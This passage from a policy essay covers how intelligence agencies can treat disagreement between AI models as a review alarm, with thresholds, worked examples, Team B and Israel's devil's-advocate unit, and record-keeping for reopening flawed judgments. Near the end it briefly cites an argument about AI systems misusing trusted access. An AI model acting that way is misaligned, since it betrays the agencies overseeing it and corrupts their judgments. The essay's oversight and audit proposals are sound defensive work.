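Suppose models X and Y give the same probability on average, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between single runs then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Random variation alone would produce a gap of more than 5.5 points about 5% of the time, or about 50 false disagreements in 1,000 judgments. If each model's answer were the average of five runs, the gap exceeded 5% of the time would fall to 2.5 points.

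Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time on every question, two runs will differ on 9.5% of questions. A second copy of X would then flag 95 questions in 1,000, nearly as many as Y flagged in the four-option example.

Repeated runs may also be useful in themselves. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that running one cheap model three times, and accepting a proof only if all three runs passed it, gave much of the benefit of consulting several models. This is another reason to compare Y with extra runs of X before paying for Y.

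### Setting a threshold from the costs

Once an agency knows the normal variation, it has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a review. A low threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with five deliberately disturbed runs of one model. Accepting an answer only when all five runs agreed cut error rates from 40–70% to below 15%, but left more questions unanswered.

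The right threshold depends on two costs. Let M be the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm, including reviewers' time and any delay. If a judgment has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it alone costs p × M on average, and reviewing it costs (1 − p) × F. A review is worthwhile when the first is larger, which means:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should review any judgment with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being wrong.

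To set a threshold for this warning, the agency needs past judgments with known outcomes. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 judgments were wrong, and the assessor recorded the gap between two models' probabilities for every judgment. The last three columns give the total penalty, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Review if the gap is more than | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost if a missed error costs 3 | Cost if it costs 10 | Cost if it costs 30 |
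|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never review | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 points | 34 | 46 | 244 | 706 | 2,026 |
| 20 points | 54 | 126 | 264 | 586 | 1,506 |
| 10 points | 76 | 324 | 396 | 564 | 1,044 |
| Review everything | 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The best threshold is 30 points if a missed error is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and 10 points if it is ten times as harmful. If it is thirty times as harmful, the agency should review every judgment, because even those on which the models nearly agree are wrong 4% of the time. A missed error in an estimate that could lead to war may be far more harmful than that. For such estimates, the agency can use disagreement to decide which judgments to review first, but it should still review all of them.

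The table assumes that reviewers correct every error they examine. If they corrected only half, a review would prevent half as much harm. When a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for p would then rise from 9% to about 17%, and the best threshold would move from 10 points to 20. An agency with enough past judgments should also set separate thresholds for different subjects, since a gap that is unusual for missile tests may be routine for elections.

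Disagreement may also only identify hard questions. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of investment returns, each made by seven differently instructed versions of Google's Gemini. The average error was 10.3 percentage points for the 25% of forecasts with the least disagreement and 21.1 for the 25% with the most. Forecasting no change would have produced almost the same errors in the same two groups, 9.9 and 21.2. The versions disagreed most about assets whose prices moved a lot, and anyone could have identified those assets from past prices.

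Choosing the assets with the steadiest prices produced even smaller errors, averaging 8.0 points, but that advantage nearly vanished when Ramdowar left out one of the four periods. The models were all versions from a single developer, so models from different developers might do better. An agency should still test its alarm against a simple rule, such as reviewing every judgment on subjects where past estimates were often wrong. If the rule catches as many errors with the same number of reviews, the second model adds little as an alarm.

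### When every model is fooled

Comparing models gives no warning if they all make the same mistake, whether from shared training or from the same bad evidence.

Models that lack the same information can fail on the same questions. Wu and Xiao tested models on questions about invented vocabularies. DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Giving DeepSeek the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek wrote its own definition without seeing the source, its accuracy reached only 71%.

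Deliberate deception is more dangerous because an adversary can design it to look consistent. Suppose a hostile government feeds an informant a false story about mobile weapons factories, and both models receive his reports. If the story is plausible, both may accept it and cite the same details. The models are therefore least likely to disagree about the most convincing deceptions, which is when the agency most needs a warning.

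Gorbett and colleagues tried to find errors that two models shared by training a detector on the models' internal activity to rank the claims both accepted. In the 10% it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% of claims were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. But the detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66 on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. A new deception would probably also differ from its training data, and an agency can't inspect the internal activity of most commercial models.

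Varying the evidence is a more practical test. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasters who read identical material make highly correlated errors, and that dividing the documents among them makes some of their errors differ. An agency could give one model all the reports on a subject and a second model all except those from a single informant. On Iraq's biological weapons, the second model would have judged without the reports from the informant Curveball. A large gap between the two answers would have shown how heavily the judgment depended on him, but someone would still have had to check his story to find out whether he was lying.

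## Deciding what to do when the models disagree

An alarm shows only that two models disagree, so someone has to find out why. A difference in wording calls for a clearer question, while a difference in evidence may mean the judgment is wrong.

### Reviewing an alarm

The reviewer should be someone who did not write the judgment. A colleague should save both models' outputs, since a rerun may give different answers, and remove the models' names so that the reviewer doesn't simply side with the one the agency normally uses. The reviewer then works out what the models differ over:

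| Difference | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One model counts a border raid as an attack, and the other counts only an invasion | Fixes the definition and runs both models again |
| Sources | Only one model received an informant's report | Gives both models the same documents and checks the informant's record |
| Facts | One model counts 30,000 troops and the other 45,000 | Looks for the number in the original reports |
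| Assumptions | One model treats an announced exercise as genuine, and the other as possible cover for an attack | Writes down both assumptions and lists evidence that would tell them apart |

Wording is the first thing to check because it is the quickest to check and because it can hide a disagreement as well as create one. For example, "unlikely" may stand for a 5% chance of invasion in one model's forecast and a 35% chance in another's.

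The reviewer also has to go back to the original reporting, such as the intercept, the image or the informant's own words, rather than rely on a summary that a model may have written. If a disagreement on one point leads the reviewer to the right document, reading it can also expose a mistake that both models made on another point.

A third model should not settle the disagreement. It may share a blind spot with one of the first two, and its agreement with that model would then look like independent support. It can help find relevant passages, as long as the reviewer reads them.

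A named person then decides. They can accept either answer, reject both or conclude that the evidence can't settle the question. If the deadline arrives before they decide, the agency should publish the judgment and state that the disagreement is unresolved.

The agency also records the rejected view, its probability, the best evidence for it, the reason for rejecting it, and what new evidence would justify reconsidering it. An analyst who later finds such evidence will know why it matters.

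### An invented example: a troop buildup

Suppose Northland moves 30,000 troops near its border with Southland, and two agencies must judge whether it will invade within 30 days. Agency A uses Model X, and Agency B uses Model Y. The analysts first record their own probability estimates, which are 20% at Agency A and 30% at Agency B.

Model X then gives 15%, mainly because Northland has announced its annual exercise. Model Y gives 60%, mainly because of a report that the army has moved blood supplies to the border, which it would hardly need for an exercise. Agency A's analyst stays at 20%, and Agency B's moves to 45%.

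The agencies review any gap of more than 20 points between the models. This gap is 45 points, so a reviewer from neither agency examines it and reruns the models after each check:

| Check | What the reviewer finds | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outputs | | 15% | 60% |
| Wording | Y counted small raids as an invasion | 15% | 50% |
| Sources | X's software never retrieved the report about blood | 30% | 50% |
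| Facts | The original report mentions only refrigerated medical trucks, and a translator had added the blood | 20% | 35% |

The mistranslation made both models' estimates wrong. The probability Model X gave doubled once it received the report, so giving both models the same documents increased their agreement without correcting the error. The reviewer found the mistake only by reading the original.

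The remaining 15 points come from an assumption. When the reviewer tells the models to suppose that the exercise is genuine, both put the chance of an invasion at 5%. When told to suppose that it is a cover, both give 65%. If c is the chance that the exercise is a cover, then:

chance of invasion = 5% + 60% × c

Model X's 20% implies that c is 25%, and Model Y's 35% implies that it is 50%. The dispute has come down to one question, which the analysts can investigate. They find that medical trucks took part in three of the last five exercises, but also that this year's exercise began six weeks early. Agency A stays at 20%, while Agency B lowers its estimate from 45% to 35%. The reviewer finds Agency A's case stronger and makes it the main judgment, and Agency B records a dissent. The policymaker reads:

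> Northland will probably not invade Southland in the next 30 days (about a 20% chance of invasion). Its troops are most likely at the border for the annual exercise. Agency B puts the chance at 35%, because the exercise began six weeks early and could be cover for an attack. The agencies agree about what the troops have done so far. Both would raise their estimates sharply if the troops stayed after the exercise ends on October 20 or if ammunition left the main depots. An earlier report that the army had moved blood supplies to the border was a mistranslation.

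The policymaker can weigh these reasons without knowing the models' names. The agencies keep the names and the reviewer's notes in the estimate's supporting file.

### Why averaging or voting removes the warning

If software had averaged the first two outputs, the policymaker would have read that the chance of invasion was about 38%. The average would have been the same if both outputs had been 38%, so nobody would have had a reason to look for the missing report or check the translation.

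Averaging the final answers would also hide how much the estimate would change if the reader found out whether the exercise is genuine. The average, 27.5%, is reasonable for someone who can't learn more, but the chance is 5% if the exercise is genuine and 65% if it is a cover.

A majority vote discards even more. Suppose a third model had put the chance at 25%. If the software counts anything below 50% as "no," the vote is two to one against an invasion, and the policymaker reads "no." Two models that often make the same mistakes will also keep outvoting the model that the agency added because its mistakes differ. Software that has models discuss a question until they agree can also hide the warning.

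Averaging the models' answers can still be more accurate over many questions. An agency can calculate an average as long as it shows reviewers the separate answers first and tells readers about any important difference that remains.

### Team B

In 1976, the United States organized a disagreement in which one panel, unlike the reviewer in the example, had a stake in the answer. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought National Intelligence Estimates underestimated Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed that outside experts analyze the same data as the government's analysts. CIA Director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

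Three outside panels made up Team B. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the two panels on technical questions, missile accuracy and air defense, had a productive exchange with the agencies' analysts, but the third, on Soviet objectives, did not. The committee concluded that the third panel's members reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion," and that the panel's composition had predetermined the outcome.

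Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, chaired that panel. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalled officials telling him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He chose two members from a CIA list and proposed the others himself. He wrote that the CIA did the recruiting, but the Senate committee found that members of the advisory board took an active role in it. The panel argued enough to consider separate majority and minority statements, but it kept editing until it had a consensus, so readers couldn't see where its members disagreed.

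Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet strategy, later compared the panel's claims with what happened, in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*:

| Team B's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | It did not |
| It might turn its SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones | It converted none |
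| The needs of the civilian economy would not restrain its strategic forces | Its leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

The panel also overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles. It found no intelligence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines, and treated that absence as ominous, much as analysts in 2002 dismissed Iraq's denials as a cover story. Its report emphasized the belief that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if the Soviet Union had acquired that ability in theory, it probably could not have used it to make political gains.

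Team B's defenders had a serious case. The official estimate of 1966 had projected 800 to 1,200 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, but the actual number was 1,601. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that critics of past estimates could reasonably make up a panel meant to find out why those estimates had misled readers. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had criticized the procedure without asking which side was right. Pipes thought analysts were "mirror-imaging," or assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as Americans did. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing this habit and argues that the habit still distorts American assessments.

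By Wallop's own test, the panel did badly on weapons. Soviet intentions are harder to judge, but Garthoff wrote that no evidence had emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war. The official estimates were flawed too, overestimating every year from 1974 to 1986 how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces.

Accounts differ on how much influence the panel had. Pipes wrote that the agencies' revised position agreed with his panel's on all essential points. A CIA note sent with the 1976 estimate called the experiment worthwhile but denied that pressure from Team B had shaped the estimate's judgments. Garthoff thought the panel's direct effect was small. The estimate already contained dissents from both directions. The military services believed the Soviet Union was seeking a dominant position in the world, while the State Department doubted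 that Soviet leaders expected any strategic gain large enough to change their behavior.

Moynihan's argument justifies asking a known critic for the best opposing case. But when organizers choose people because they disagree, their disagreement is very weak evidence of a mistake. Readers have to judge such a panel by its arguments. An agency that wants to use a second model to detect possible mistakes should choose it for its record on past questions, before anyone sees its answer to the current one.

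The debate was uneven because the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face generals, former officials and professors. Pipes described one of the young analysts falling silent when asked a question. A model's answer could similarly prevail because it is fluently argued, so a reviewer should compare the evidence for each answer in writing.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In 1974, a year after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, Israel's military intelligence service created a permanent department to check and contradict other branches' assessments, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. The department, often called the devil's-advocate unit, later shrank to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

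In September 2023, the prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas, which governed Gaza, and that Hamas wanted quiet. The unit's head challenged this view four times, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relied on a Channel 12 report. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, and spoke at an annual strategic assessment on September 26 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on September 27.

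The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority recovering. Hamas attacked on October 7. The account comes from a letter the officer wrote that December. The reported warnings also gave no date or method, so leaders could have believed them and still been surprised by the scale of the assault.

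Leaders had more specific warnings from elsewhere. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe a military intelligence sergeant who wrote that Hamas had practiced its invasion plan and had forces able to carry it out. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Hanauer and Connell blame leaders who would not question their assumptions and a hierarchy that stifled dissent, and add that dissenters remained outside any formal analytic process.

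Aharon Haliva, who led military intelligence at the time, later said he would not have believed even a definitive warning the night before, according to All Israel News. If so, a better-written note from the unit would probably have made little difference. An agency can at least require anyone who rejects a warning to answer it in writing and name the evidence that would change their mind. The answer might still be bad, but others could see its weaknesses and watch for that evidence.

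A devil's advocate's objections also give little warning of error, because its job is to object. Suppose such a unit objects to 95% of wrong assessments and 90% of correct ones, and 10% of all assessments are wrong. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong only from 10% to 10.5%. By contrast, when two models with overlapping errors disagreed in the earlier yes-or-no example, the chance that Model X was wrong was 50%.

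If an agency instructs a model to argue against every draft, the fact that it objects to one is almost no evidence that the draft is wrong. The analyst should still read the objections, since some may be good.

### How officials could misuse disagreement

An official with access to several models can more easily find one that gives the answer they want. Suppose the official is wrong, and each of five models has a 10% chance of agreeing with them anyway. The chance that at least one agrees is 41% if the models err independently, but 10% if they always err together. Using a mix of models therefore raises the risk that an official finds support for a wrong view, even as it exposes more mistakes. An official can do much the same with one model by rewording the question until the answer changes.

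To prevent this, the agency should name the models and settle the question's wording before anyone runs them. It should also log every run and give reviewers all the answers. An official can add another model later, but the record should show when and why they added it.

Busy managers may come to treat disagreement between the models as noise. Even a useful alarm can be wrong more often than right, and a manager who has seen ten false alarms in a row may stop reading the reviews. The agency should require a short written answer to each alarm and track how many alarms lead to changes. If there are too many to review, it should openly raise the threshold for an alarm, so that everyone knows which disagreements it no longer checks.

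An official could also use a disagreement between models as a reason to dismiss an unwelcome judgment, even though a judgment that survives a review deserves more confidence than it did before the review. In the example, an official who opposed sending aid to Southland could quote Model X's 15% and ignore Agency B's dissent. One who favored aid could quote Model Y's 60%, although the reviewer had found that part of that figure rested on a mistranslation.

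An auditor can look for such bias by comparing how often officials demand reviews of welcome and unwelcome judgments when the models disagree by similar amounts. If officials demand a review of 30% of the unwelcome judgments and 5% of the welcome ones, they are probably using the disagreement to delay bad news. Agencies can avoid much of this bias by starting a review automatically whenever the gap between the models passes the threshold.

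### What section 6603 covers

Officials could also try to change the model itself. Congress addressed part of this risk in section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defense act (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The section requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence community's AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that run on classified systems. It also calls for testing standards proportionate to risk and secure places where agencies can test models before buying them.

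Under another clause, nothing in these requirements "shall be construed" to authorize an intelligence employee to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint." This prevents officials from claiming that the new requirements give them this power, but it does not forbid the practice or set a penalty, so an official might claim authority from another law. The clause is therefore narrower than the prohibition described in ETO AGORA's summary.

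The section also leaves several other routes open:

- **Choosing a model.** An official can switch to a vendor whose model already gives the preferred answer.
- **Instructions and tuning.** Agency staff can write prompts that favor a conclusion, or train a copy of the model themselves, without directing a vendor to do anything.
- **Officials elsewhere.** The clause does not restrict departments outside the intelligence community.
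- **The meaning of "viewpoint."** The section does not define it. If a model predicts too many wars, a request to correct it could be an ordinary repair or an attempt to get more reassuring answers.

The testing standards might help, but the section doesn't require anyone to compare how different models answer the same question. Its example uses are machine translation and recognizing objects in images, which are very different from drafting a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions.

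The government already uses contracts to set some conditions on models' viewpoints. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language to carry out President Trump's 2025 order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which would suit intelligence work. It also bars responses manipulated in favor of "ideological dogmas." Its example is diversity, equity and inclusion, so officials have to decide what else counts as a dogma. DIA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so its buyers may have to work out how this language fits with section 6603.

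An agency can protect itself by recording every change it asks a vendor to make and why. It can then test the old and new versions of the model on the same past questions, including some where officials disliked the true answer. Accuracy on those questions should improve if the change is a real repair, but drop on some of them if it only favors one side.

### Records for reopening past judgments

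Sometimes an agency will discover a model's fault only after the model has influenced many judgments. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) argues that a company can then repair the model, but only the government can recall an estimate or reconsider the decisions based on it. Agencies would therefore need to track what each AI system can access and which products it influences, and to recheck models periodically after approving them.

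Graves focuses mainly on AI systems that misuse trusted access, and treats ordinary wrong answers as a separate accuracy problem. But the agency needs much the same records in both cases. If a model has misread a technical term for six months, the agency has to find the affected papers, whatever caused the mistake.

Existing American rules help a reviewer trace a judgment back to the reports behind it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and explain changes from earlier judgments. Directive 206, on sourcing, requires citations in finished analysis. But a citation to an informant's report doesn't show whether a model translated it, or which other reports the model set aside.

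For each key judgment, the agency should therefore also keep:

- the exact version of each model, the date and the task it performed
- the prompts, the documents the software retrieved and the model's outputs
- the analyst's judgment before and after seeing the model's answer
- any alarm, the reviewer's decision and the losing view
- a list of who received the paper and which later papers relied on it

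Suppose an agency learns that version 4 of Model X has been translating a military term in one foreign language as "retired" when it means "in reserve," so some estimates count too few tanks. The agency's records show that version 4 contributed to 2,000 papers. It translated reports from that language for 240 of them, and the term appears in 60 of those. In 15 of the 60, a key judgment relied on the mistranslated passage. The agency can reopen those 15 first, starting with any that could affect a decision still to come. Without a record of which tasks the model did and which documents it worked on, the agency would have to search all 2,000.

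Analysts should redo these judgments from the original reports, using a different model or none. If four of the 15 change, the agency has to correct the later papers that relied on them and notify every recipient. Otherwise the mistakes can keep circulating, as a report from a known fabricator did before the Iraq war.

Other agencies that used version 4 also need to know about the fault. If one of them reached the same conclusion about the number of tanks, readers may have taken the agreement as confirmation. The agencies should check whether both conclusions relied on the mistranslation, and tell readers if they did.

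The agency may also need to run the faulty version again to find out which answers it affected. A company that hosts a model can withdraw an old version at any time, so the contract should require the company to keep that version available or give the agency a copy. The records need strong protection, because anyone who stole them would learn what the agency believed, which sources it relied on and where its analysts had doubts.
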